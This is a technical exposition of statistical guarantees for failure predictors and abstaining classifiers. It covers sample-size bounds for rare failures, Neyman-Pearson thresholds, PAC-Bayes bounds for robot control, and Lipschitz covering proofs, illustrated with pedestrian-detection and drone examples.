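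For infinite classes, the method may never answer a new input, even when d is small. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, all inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other in a plane, and a straight line between the arcs separates the two labels. Between any two neighbouring sampled points on an arc, a line can cut off a small piece of the arc and give it the opposite label while still fitting every example. Each new input falls in such a piece, so the method abstains on it, however many examples it has seen.

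Less contrived distributions also cause trouble as the number of measurements grows. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions in k dimensions and the true boundary is flat, the bound on the abstention rate is of order (log n)^(k²)/n for a fixed δ. Ignoring constants, the bound is 3.6% for two dimensions and a million examples. For ten dimensions, it doesn't fall below 100% until n exceeds 10^280. The true abstention rate may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

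The guarantee no longer holds when the data are noisy. Suppose the true cutoff is 10 degrees, but the classifier fails on an image at 10.5 degrees because a pedestrian is wearing a dark coat. If the next success is at 11 degrees, every cutoff that fits the data lies between 10.5 and 11 degrees. The method therefore discards the true cutoff and wrongly predicts failure between 10 and 10.5 degrees without abstaining. If the data also include a success at 10.2 degrees, no cutoff fits.

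El-Yaniv and Wiener extend the method to noisy labels in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. Whenever the extended method accepts an input, it gives the same answer as the best hypothesis in the class. That answer can still be wrong, and finding it requires minimising the number of errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

All of these results assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from any other distribution Q. For example, P could cover Phoenix in summer and Q Oslo in winter. The learner returns a classifier and a set of inputs that it will classify. The correct labelling must belong to a known class of VC dimension d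 and be the same under P and Q.

The method, called Rejectron, first trains a classifier h that fits the labelled examples. It then searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with h on all the labelled examples but disagrees on many of the unlabelled test inputs. It rejects every test input on which the two disagree and repeats the search among the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

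The correct labelling agrees with h on the training examples, so it is a possible rival. The search therefore continues as long as the inputs that h gets wrong and the method still accepts make up more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round rejects a training example, so the method also rejects few new inputs from P.

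With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs from Q that the method accepts and gets wrong is at most 2ε\*, and the share of inputs from P that it rejects is at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, ε\* is 3.4%, so the guarantee allows errors on 6.8% of all the images from Oslo. That total includes rejected images, so if the method rejects 90% of the images, up to 68% of the accepted ones could be wrong.

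Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the share of Oslo images the method rejects is at most the rejection rate in Phoenix plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 1 if the distributions do not overlap, and the bound then allows the method to reject every Oslo image. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that ε\* has the best possible order in d and n, up to logarithmic factors. Handling arbitrary test inputs therefore takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples even without noise, whereas d/ε would be enough if the test inputs all came from P. If the best hypothesis in the class misclassifies a share η of inputs in both cities, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is roughly 10% when η is 1%.

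The guarantee also depends on seeing a batch of test inputs before deciding which ones to reject. Without a batch, an adversary could find one image on which h is wrong and send it repeatedly, because the image would look normal on its own and only the cluster of copies would reveal the attack. Working in batches suits a platform that reviews a day's uploads overnight. A car could send its recordings to such a system each evening, but it would have no batch to compare on its first drive into unfamiliar conditions.

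### Why the bounds are loose for neural networks

The VC dimension of common neural networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For a failure predictor with a million weights and ε = 0.01, even the lower rate requires on the order of 100 million examples. Ben-David and colleagues recall a well-known experiment in which deep networks fitted randomly labelled training data almost perfectly. A class that can fit more than half of all possible labellings of n images has a VC dimension of at least about n/2. The bound on the error rate after n examples is then of order 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

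Methods based on agreement fail for the same reason. Such a method adds a new image to the training data with each label in turn, and abstains if each version can be fitted by some hypothesis. A network flexible enough to fit random labels can almost always fit either version, so the method would abstain on nearly every image.

The networks that engineers train often do well on new images, but a VC bound has to hold for the worst member of the class and the worst distribution. The bound can also have a large constant. Mathiasen and colleagues prove the optimal rate with a constant of 2 × 10^8, so for d = 10 and δ = 0.05 their bound exceeds 100% until there are more than three billion examples. PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over many networks, are tighter, and testing one fixed network on fresh data gives a bound that doesn't depend on d.

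In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) try to tighten the bound on a fixed network's error rate with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network gives the right answer throughout some region of inputs. With 100 test inputs, an observed error rate of 5% and δ = 0.05, the standard bound adds a margin of 12.2 percentage points, for an upper limit of 17.2%. If the verified region contains a known share of all inputs, errors can occur only in the remaining share, so the margin should shrink.

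They report that a verified region with 21% of all inputs halves δ for a given margin and halves the margin for a given δ. Their formula supports only the reduction in δ. At a δ of 0.05, the region reduces the margin from 12.2 to about 10.9 points, and halving the margin would take a region with more than half of all inputs. Quadrupling the number of test inputs would also halve the margin, though their table lists the necessary increase as 4,300%. The formula treats the observed error rate as fixed, even though it depends on which test inputs the engineer drew. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 10.2% on the error rate for the same 100 inputs, without any verified region.

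Walker and Lomuscio leave the practical use of their method to future work. The engineer would need additional data to estimate how many future inputs fall in the verified region, and she would have to choose that region independently of the test inputs. Existing tools usually verify a small neighbourhood around one image at a time. A new camera image almost never falls within such a neighbourhood, so even thousands of neighbourhoods may contain a negligible share of the car's future images.

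## What changes when failures are rare

Suppose the pedestrian classifier improves until it fails on only one image in 1,000. A failure predictor that never raises an alarm is then right on 99.9% of images, so a predictor can meet a 1% bound on its error rate without catching any failures. To be sure the predictor misses no more than a tenth of them, the engineer needs a bound of 0.01%. For a class of predictors with VC dimension 10, at 95% confidence, the standard formulas give a sample size of about 130,000 labelled images if some member of the class predicts every failure correctly, and about 1.3 billion if none does.

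Training runs into the same problem. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, split the error rate into two parts:

error rate = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

When the failure rate p is 0.001, lowering the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the error rate about as much as catching every failure instead of none. Minimising the average error therefore often produces a predictor that never raises an alarm. A useful guarantee has to bound the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

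### How many failures a guarantee needs

Suppose the engineer has a finished predictor with a fixed threshold and tests it on failures that were not used to build it. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching n independent failures in a row would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. If the predictor catches all 59 failures, she can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most 5%. If it misses one, she needs 93 failures in total to reach the same conclusion.

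| Miss rate to certify | Failures needed if none is missed | Failures needed if one is missed | Random images that contain the failures in the second column, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |

The last column assumes one failure per 1,000 images. At that rate, 59,000 images will contain fewer than 59 failures about half the time, so the engineer needs about 72,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least 59. She has to label them all, since she doesn't know which ones the classifier gets wrong. The failures also need to be independent. If the classifier misses the same pedestrian in 59 consecutive frames, those frames provide little more evidence than one failure.

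Rarer failures take more testing to collect, even though the number of failures needed stays the same. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) estimates that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would have one fatal crash in about 100 million miles. At that rate, collecting 59 fatal crashes would take about 5.9 billion miles of driving.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because the model succeeds on nearly all of the same 59,000 images. That many successes are enough to estimate a rate of 5% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

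### Choosing a threshold that limits misses

The engineer usually has to choose the threshold from data as well. In Neyman-Pearson classification, she limits the rate of the more serious error and then makes the other error rate as low as possible. For a failure predictor, the more serious error is normally missing a failure.

A threshold chosen to miss 5% of the recorded failures often has a true miss rate above the 5% limit, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 examples split about evenly between two classes, and chose a threshold for each at which the observed error rate was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did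 no better.

Their own method works with any model that gives each input a score. Applied to failure prediction, it has three steps:

1. Split the recorded failures in half at random, and train the predictor on one half together with the successes.
2. Score the n failures in the other half.
3. Set the threshold at one of these scores, so that m of the n failures score below it and would get no alarm.

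The engineer chooses the largest m for which

Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j) ≤ δ, with the sum running from j = 0 to m.

The left side is the probability of m or fewer misses among n failures if the true miss rate were α. When the condition holds, the true miss rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. When α and δ are both 5%, the rule allows no misses among 59 failures, one among 100 and 38 among 1,000.

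With few failures, this caution causes many false alarms. Suppose failure scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and success scores with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. Someone who knew both distributions could miss exactly 5% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 36%. With 1,000 held-out failures, the rule typically gives a false-alarm rate of about 41%. With only 59, the threshold must be the lowest failure score, and the false-alarm rate is typically about 61%.

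If n, the number of held-out failures, is below log δ / log(1 − α), none of their scores works as a threshold. The minimum is again 59. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a lung cancer dataset that has only 31 patients with the rarer type. Since the original method uses half of the failures for training, the engineer needs 118 failures in total, which means sampling about 118,000 random images.

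The 2018 paper avoids this minimum by assuming that the measurements in both classes follow bell curves of the same shape. The engineer can then compute the threshold from estimated averages and spreads. The assumption is hard to defend for an image classifier whose failures have several unrelated causes, such as glare and dark clothing. An error in the assumed shape matters most in the tail, where the threshold lies, and a small sample of failures is unlikely to reveal the error.

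### Why most alarms are false

Even a predictor with good error rates can have low alarm precision. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm on 5% of successes. Among 100,000 images with 100 failures, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.8% of its alarms are correct. In general, Bayes' rule gives

alarm precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

where m is now the miss rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The table shows how precision falls for this predictor, and how low its false-alarm rate would have to be for half of its alarms to be correct.

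| Failure rate | Alarm precision with 5% false alarms | False-alarm rate at which half of alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.090% |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.0090% |

The engineer can verify a false-alarm rate of 0.09% by testing the predictor on about 3,300 successes and finding no false alarms. It is much harder to build a predictor that reaches this rate and still catches 90% of failures.

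A monitor with low precision can still be useful. At 1.8%, there are about 55 false alarms for each correct one, so the monitor does more good than harm if preventing one failure outweighs 55 needless reactions. That may be true when the car only slows down slightly and the failure is hitting a pedestrian. It is less likely when each alarm makes the car stop or prompts a human operator to take over, especially if the operator begins to ignore the alarms.

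### A proven bound for robots

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid, Snyder and colleagues trained failure predictors for a drone and a robot arm and proved bounds on the predictors' error rates. Each base model was a policy, a program that chooses the robot's movements from camera images.

Images from the same run depend on one another, so Farid and colleagues treat a whole run as one example. They draw environments, such as arrangements of obstacles, independently from a fixed distribution and run the policy once in each, which makes the runs independent. The predictor is right about a failed run if it raises at least one alarm before the failure, and right about a successful run if it raises none.

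This lets them use a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution over network weights. They choose one distribution, the prior, before using the N training runs, and then adjust it to fit those runs, which gives the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Farid and colleagues trained their networks to minimise the right-hand side, so training itself favoured a low bound.

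They also use a simple example to show why a bound on the total error is not enough. The robot observes a number o but not a second number e. Both are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if o + e is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. For any o between 0 and 1, the probability of failure is o/2, which is at most one half. The predictor with the lowest total error therefore never raises an alarm and misses every failure, however much data it learns from.

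If the miss rate and the false-alarm rate count equally instead, the best predictor raises an alarm whenever o exceeds 0.25. It catches 94% of failures but also raises false alarms on 29% of successes. Farid and colleagues therefore introduce a class-conditional error, a weighted sum of the two rates in which the engineer chooses the weights. The bound on this error must account for uncertainty about the failure rate, because the data give only an estimate of it.

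#### The trials

In simulation, the drone chose a path from a depth image, which records the distance to each visible surface. It crashed in 25.3% of runs in the standard setting, where obstacles were placed at random, and in 51.4% of runs in the other setting, where Farid and colleagues hid additional obstacles behind the visible ones. The predictor received 20 images a second and had to raise the alarm about half a second before a crash, because the drone needed that long to stop. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior and its bound.

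The arm had to lift one of three mugs from a table. A run counted as a failure if the arm didn't lift the mug or pressed on it too hard. Farid and colleagues tested three versions of the policy, with failure rates of about 12%, 22% and 47%. They used half as many environments as they had for the drone.

| Task | Bound on total error | Error in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
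| Drone, standard | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds hold in simulation and are about 3 percentage points above the measured errors. On the real arm, the middle policy's predictor erred in 13.3% of trials, slightly above its bound, but 30 trials are too few to show that the bound fails. The theorem also doesn't cover the move from simulated to real images.

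The drone's predictors missed none of the 11 failures on the real robot, and all three errors were false alarms. In the setting with hidden obstacles, they predicted all nine failures. A true miss rate of up to 28% is compatible with nine out of nine, by the same calculation that gave 59.

#### What happens at lower failure rates

The base policies failed in about 12% to 51% of runs, so the trials did not test rare failures. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a success rate of 99.9% may require a very large number of training runs.

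With 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 2 percentage points above the training error, even if the posterior equals the prior. If the model fails on 0.1% of inputs, a predictor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.1%, one-twentieth of that margin.

The class-conditional bound does no better at this failure rate. To bound the miss rate alone, it divides the PAC-Bayes margin by the failure rate, which multiplies the margin by about 4 in the standard drone setting but by 1,000 when one run in 1,000 fails. Reducing the margin on the miss rate to 5 percentage points would then take about 3 billion runs, including about 3 million failures. The rarer failures are, the more of them are needed to reduce this margin to a given size. Farid and colleagues' remark that a given confidence takes only a fixed number of examples of the rarer class applies only to the part of their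 bound that allows for uncertainty about the failure rate.

Aghbalou and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier work on unbalanced classes, where the margins were proportional to 1/(p√n) and so were uninformative once p fell below 1/√n. For the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, they proved a margin proportional to 1/√(np), up to a logarithmic factor, where np is the expected number of failures among n examples. The improvement comes from using the variance of the misses. A quantity that is zero on 999 examples out of 1,000 has a low variance, so its average fluctuates much less than its range alone would suggest. Under a further condition on the noise, the margin is proportional to 1/(np).

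The result also applies to nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the k most similar examples. They work on rare failures only if kp is large enough that a typical group of neighbours contains many failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, k has to be well above 1,000.

#### The comparison with conformal prediction

Farid and colleagues compare their bound with conformal prediction, which uses calibration data to set a threshold and gives a guarantee that holds on average. The margin in conformal prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the rate of roughly 1/√N for their bound. When they applied conformal prediction to their simple example with a target error of 5%, the average error met the target, but many individual predictors missed it.

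They argue that reducing the share of such predictors is difficult with conformal methods and easy with PAC-Bayes, where the engineer only has to lower δ. But the rule of Tong and colleagues also gives a high-probability guarantee, simply by using a stricter threshold on independent held-out failures. When failures are rare, this rule needs dozens of them, while the PAC-Bayes formula needs millions. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that its bound covers a predictor fitted to the same runs that produced the bound.

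### What reweighting and resampling change

The usual remedies for rare failures change the training data or the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each failure, often by 1/p, where p is the failure rate, so that failures and successes count equally overall. According to Aghbalou and colleagues, the ideal predictor then raises an alarm on every input whose error probability exceeds p. Without weights, it does so only when that probability exceeds one half.

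Importance weights have less effect on large neural networks, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left to reweight. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights matter early in training but that their effect fades if the network can separate the classes in its training data.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. Without loss re-weighting, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 of training, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With re-weighting, it improved on common and rare digits at a similar pace by step 70.

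In a simplified mathematical model of a network, the weights affect only the order of learning, and training ends in the same state with or without them. The rare classes lag by a factor that grows with the square root of the imbalance, so the factor would be about 32 for an imbalance of 1,000 to 1. An engineer who wants to benefit from the weights therefore has to stop training early, and she needs more failures that she has not trained on to choose when to stop.

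Resampling directly increases the proportion of failures in the training data by copying failures, discarding successes or creating artificial failures. SMOTE, a common method, creates artificial failures by interpolating between similar real ones.

*Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on simulated drone flights. A recurrent network classified short windows of flight data as safe or unsafe, where unsafe meant that the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Safe windows outnumbered unsafe ones by 76 to 1 in the training data and by 13 to 1 in the test data, which was not rebalanced.

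| Training method | Unsafe windows caught | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 50% | 87% |
| Class weighting | 50% | 84% |
| SMOTE | 58% | 56% |
| Random removal of safe windows | 59% | 44% |
| U-Balance | 81% | 79% |

SMOTE and the removal of safe windows mostly traded misses for false alarms, which the engineer could also have done by lowering the threshold. The class-weighting result is hard to interpret because tuning selected almost equal weights for the two classes.

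Ayotunde and colleagues' method, U-Balance, did much better. It trains a model on experts' judgements of which flights were erratic, then relabels some of the most erratic safe windows as unsafe. The relabelled windows, about 2% of the training data, were on average 1.9 metres from the nearest obstacle, compared with 10.9 metres for the other safe windows. In effect, the method adds near misses to the failures. Much of its gain may come from the information the experts added, since no method that only reweighted or resampled the existing labels did nearly as well.

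Its precision would still be low if unsafe windows were rarer. The figures in the table imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. If one window in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 5% of alarms would be correct.

None of these methods invalidates a guarantee if the engineer applies it only to the training data. On calibration or test data, the effect depends on the method:

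- Copying failures makes a bound on the miss rate invalid. If the engineer copies six failures ten times each and the predictor catches all 60 copies, she may believe that she has certified a miss rate of 5%. Six independent failures certify only 39%.
- Artificial failures from SMOTE aren't independent draws from the real distribution either, so they can't count towards the 59.
- Discarding successes at random leaves both error rates valid but inflates the precision. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and successes, the predictor that catches 90% of failures with 5% false alarms has a precision of 95%. The engineer has to recompute it with the real failure rate, which gives 1.8%.

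### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can produce failures much faster than ordinary driving, especially if a search algorithm adjusts the scene until the system fails. The flights in the drone experiment came from such a search, which added and moved obstacles until the collision-avoidance software struggled to find a safe path. The search produces many more failures to train on, but it also changes which failures are common.

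Suppose a predictor misses 1% of failures caused by glare and 30% of those caused by dark clothing. If glare causes 90% of the failures that the search finds and dark clothing causes the rest, the predictor misses 3.9% of them. If each cause accounts for half of the failures on the road, it misses 15.5% there. Even thousands of failures from the search would confirm only the 3.9% figure. A guarantee for the road requires a sample with the same mix of failures as the road, or a correction for the difference.

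*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) aims to estimate the probability of a dangerous situation under standard traffic conditions, such as the time to collision dropping below a limit. Importance sampling makes this possible by weighting each simulated case to correct for how often the search produced it. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most methods of this kind had therefore handled only short scenes with few other vehicles.

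### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue that rare failures are hard to learn from even when the data contain them. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its weights, from a batch of examples. At one failure per 1,000 images, a batch of 1,000 contains no failure 37% of the time. The ordinary images add noise to the estimate but, in Liu and Feng's model, contribute nothing to its average. They prove that setting the ordinary images' contributions to zero leaves the average unchanged and multiplies the variance by at most the share of images that remain. If that share is one in a million, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

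The size of this reduction depends on the assumption that individual gradients are about as large for ordinary images as for critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible at the start of training. Later, when a network already classifies ordinary images confidently, their gradients are very small and add less noise than the theorem assumes.

The remedy also requires knowing which data are critical. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because a system also has to learn from near misses that it handled well. Even in a crash recording, the early part may be uninformative if the danger arose only later. For a failure predictor, this requirement is partly circular, because finding the critical inputs is the task it is meant to learn.

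In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking over obstacles, in which ordinary moments outnumbered critical ones by 12,600 to 1 and 15,600 to 1. They first trained a model to score critical moments above ordinary ones, then used its scores to discard the easiest cases. In the landing task, this removed 95% of the ordinary moments and kept 99.3% of the critical ones, reducing the imbalance to about 630 to 1. They then trained a classifier on the remaining, harder cases and fine-tuned its last layers using only episodes that ended in a critical event.

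The final landing model correctly identified 99.18% of critical moments and 99.06% of ordinary ones. With 12,600 ordinary moments for every critical one, a false-alarm rate of 0.94% means that only about one alarm in 120 is correct, though Bai and colleagues describe the model's results as high precision. The walking model correctly identified 93.09% of critical moments and 91.66% of ordinary ones, which gives about one correct alarm in 1,400.

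The engineer can also train a monitor without any failures, so she doesn't have to wait for them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) does this for robots, on the grounds that nobody can list every way a robot might fail. However, successful runs alone can only support a guarantee on the false-alarm rate. She still needs at least 59 failures to certify a miss rate of 5%.

Experiments on real robots still mostly use tasks at which the robots often fail. *ReAP* (2026) tests a monitor on robots that fold cloth, stack plates and pick up cubes, with failure rates of 40%, 25% and 50% respectively. On plate stacking, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. If both were 90%, three-quarters of the monitor's alarms would be correct at the 25% failure rate,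 but fewer than one in 100 would be correct if the robot failed once in 1,000 attempts.

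## What Lipschitz constraints add

A yes-or-no failure label shows only whether a run failed, but many simulators also measure by how much it passed or failed. Suppose a simulated car must stop at least 2 metres from a pedestrian. If it stops 5 metres away, its safety margin is 3 metres. If it stops 1.5 metres away, the margin is −0.5 metres and the run counts as a failure. When failures are rare, these margins let an engineer learn from the successful runs as well.

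To do so, she has to assume that the margin can't change too abruptly. Let g(x) be the margin at input x. The function g has Lipschitz constant L if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′) for all inputs x and x′.

A Lipschitz bound on the system is an assumption that can be false, but if it holds, it can support a proof that no input in some region fails. An engineer can also build a failure predictor whose score has a chosen Lipschitz constant. This constraint holds by design, but it limits only how fast the score changes, so it guarantees only that small changes to an input won't switch the alarm on or off.

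### How many samples prove a region safe

If the margin at x is γ, the margin at any other input is at least γ minus L times its distance from x, so no input within γ/L of x can fail. Suppose the sun's height is the only input and the margin changes by at most 0.2 metres per degree. A margin of 3 metres at 20 degrees then rules out failures between 5 and 35 degrees. If a run at 2 degrees fails by 0.5 metres, every input less than 2.5 degrees away also fails.

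With d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, let the distance between two points be their largest difference in any one input (the maximum norm). The inputs within γ/L of a sample then form a small cube with sides of length 2γ/L. If every sample has a margin of at least γ, the engineer can fill the whole unit cube with L/2γ small cubes along each side, so she needs

(L/2γ)^d samples.

For L/2γ = 10, this gives:

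| Number of inputs | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10 billion |
| 784 (a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels) | 10^784 |

If all margins equal γ and the engineer knows nothing about g except L, no method can succeed with fewer samples. With fewer, some input would lie further than γ/L from every sample, and a function that decreases at rate L away from each sample would be negative there. The argument can therefore be used for a simulator with a few settings but not for images.

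*ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning during operation to check whether a model of the system can still explain the recorded data. If a simulated run differs too much from the data, it rules out a neighbourhood of parameter values. Since a uniform grid soon becomes too large, *ModelGuard* samples parameter values at random and reports the share of the parameter space it has ruled out.

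### Proofs for systems that change over time

For a drone, the input x might be its state, meaning its position and speed. To prove that the drone never reaches an unsafe state, engineers often look for a barrier certificate, a function that is low on all starting states, high on all unsafe ones, and never rises as the drone flies. They can write these requirements as h(x) ≤ 0 for every state x, but they can test them only at sampled states.

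Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey, give a theorem that closes this gap. Let μ be the largest value of h among the samples, let ρ be a distance within which every state has a sample, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of h. If

μ + Lρ ≤ 0,

then h(x) ≤ 0 at every state, without exception. This is the covering argument again, since it requires the worst sample to have a margin of at least Lρ. With a grid, the conclusion is certain. With random samples, it holds only with a chosen confidence, because an unlucky draw may leave a large gap. If the inequality fails, the engineer learns nothing about safety and has to sample more densely or find a different certificate.

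The survey contrasts this with the scenario approach, which needs no Lipschitz constant. With (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + v + 1) random samples, where v is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate, the scenario approach guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that h(x) ≤ 0 for all but a share ε of states. For ten coefficients, an ε of 1% and a δ of one in ten billion, about 6,800 samples are enough, regardless of how many variables describe the state. But up to 1% of states may violate the condition, and no finite number of samples reduces that share to zero. The Lipschitz assumption removes these exceptions, but the number of samples then grows exponentially with the number of variables. Both methods require the engineer to start the system from many chosen states, so Samari and colleagues consider them mainly suited to simulators.

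### Sampling densely only where the margin is small

An even grid wastes samples where the margin is large. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) avoids this when proving that a system comes to rest. The proof requires a Lyapunov function, a kind of generalised energy that keeps falling. An earlier method had used 9 million evenly spaced samples for an oscillator with two variables. The new algorithm proposes a function, checks it region by region, and takes more samples only where the existing ones are inconclusive. It can also use a smaller L in regions where the system varies slowly. It needed a few thousand samples for systems with two or three variables, and in the best case less than 0.01% as many as the earlier method.

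An engineer can draw a failure map in the same way. She starts with large cells and divides a cell only if the margin at its centre is too small to settle the whole cell. The undecided cells eventually form a strip around the boundary of the failure region. If the margin grows steadily with distance from the boundary, halving the strip's width with d inputs takes about 2^(d−1) times as many samples, compared with 2^d for an even grid. With two inputs, the factor is 2 instead of 4, but with ten it is still 512 instead of 1,024. The strip never disappears, because the margin is zero on the boundary. Gaussian-process maps give a probability of failure inside the strip, but they replace the fixed limit L with a statistical model of how the margin varies.

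### Where the constant comes from

These proofs need an upper bound on L. Carpenter et al. and Hsieh et al. assume one, and the engineer may be able to derive one from the system's equations. If she has only data, the natural estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. This never exceeds the true constant, and it is too low whenever the samples miss the steepest part. Data can therefore give only a lower confidence bound on L unless they cover every input, as *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out.

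Underestimating L can make the proof worthless. Suppose the engineer believes that L is 10 and takes 100 samples on an even grid in two dimensions, each with a margin of 0.5. By the covering argument, the whole square is safe. If L is actually 15, the margin can fall to −0.25 between samples, and up to 56% of the square may fail. She can't detect the error from these samples, since all the margins are equal and the steepest observed slope is zero. She can guard against such a large error by adding random tests. If she runs 59 and all succeed, she can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the square fails, but this is the kind of statistical guarantee that the Lipschitz argument was meant to improve on.

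For any function, estimating L from random samples also gets harder as the number of input variables grows, as *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows. Two random points in a high-dimensional cube are rarely close together, so the slope between them averages out any short, steep stretch. In the worst-case analysis of *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the number of samples needed for a tolerance of δ is proportional to (1/δ)^(2d−1), where d is the number of input variables. For a tolerance of 0.1, each additional variable multiplies this term by 100.

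*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a much smaller sample size, (1/ε) ln(1/δ), or about 300 samples for an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%. But this guarantees only that the estimated limit holds for all but 1% of data drawn in the same way. The remaining 1% may include the steep stretch where the system fails, so the proof now allows exceptions. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant elsewhere. It proposes an average constant instead, which helps with learning but can't rule out a narrow failure.

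Sometimes no finite L exists. If a tiny change in the sun's height determines whether the car detects the pedestrian and stops in time or misses her and doesn't stop at all, the stopping margin jumps, much as the error probability does at the base model's decision boundary. The engineer can instead define the margin as the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its threshold, since this score usually changes continuously with the image.

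### When some of the records are wrong

For a given Lipschitz constant L, each recorded margin sets a lower and an upper limit on the margin at a new input. The highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit are the ends of the exact range of possible margins. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (Blum and Nguyen, 2026) derives this range when up to b of the records may be wrong.

If no two records contradict the Lipschitz condition, the method ignores the b highest lower limits and the b lowest upper limits and uses the next ones. An input is then certain to be safe only if at least b + 1 records are each enough to prove it safe. In the covering argument, this multiplies the number of samples needed by b + 1.

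If two records contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the range of possible values can split into separate pieces. In Blum and Nguyen's example, L is 1 and at most one record is wrong. Two records at distance 1 from the new input have values 10 and −10, and a third at distance 10 has value 0. The value at the new input must then lie between 9 and 10 or between −10 and −9. If these values are safety margins, the input is either clearly safe or clearly a failure, but the data don't show which. Their algorithm computes the exact range in time of order n² + b⁴ for n records, of which at most b are assumed wrong. If removing b records can't resolve all the contradictions, the range is empty, so either more records are wrong than the engineer assumed or her L is too small.

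### Guarantees for regions when failure is partly random

When failure is partly random, each run yields only a 0 or a 1, so the engineer has to estimate the error probability η from many runs. Barber proved that useful confidence intervals for η at each input are impossible without assumptions. *Identifying Regions of Trusted Predictions*, by Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues, shows that they become possible if η has a known Lipschitz constant λ. Because η jumps at the base model's decision boundary, the engineer has to group inputs by the base model's answer and treat each group separately.

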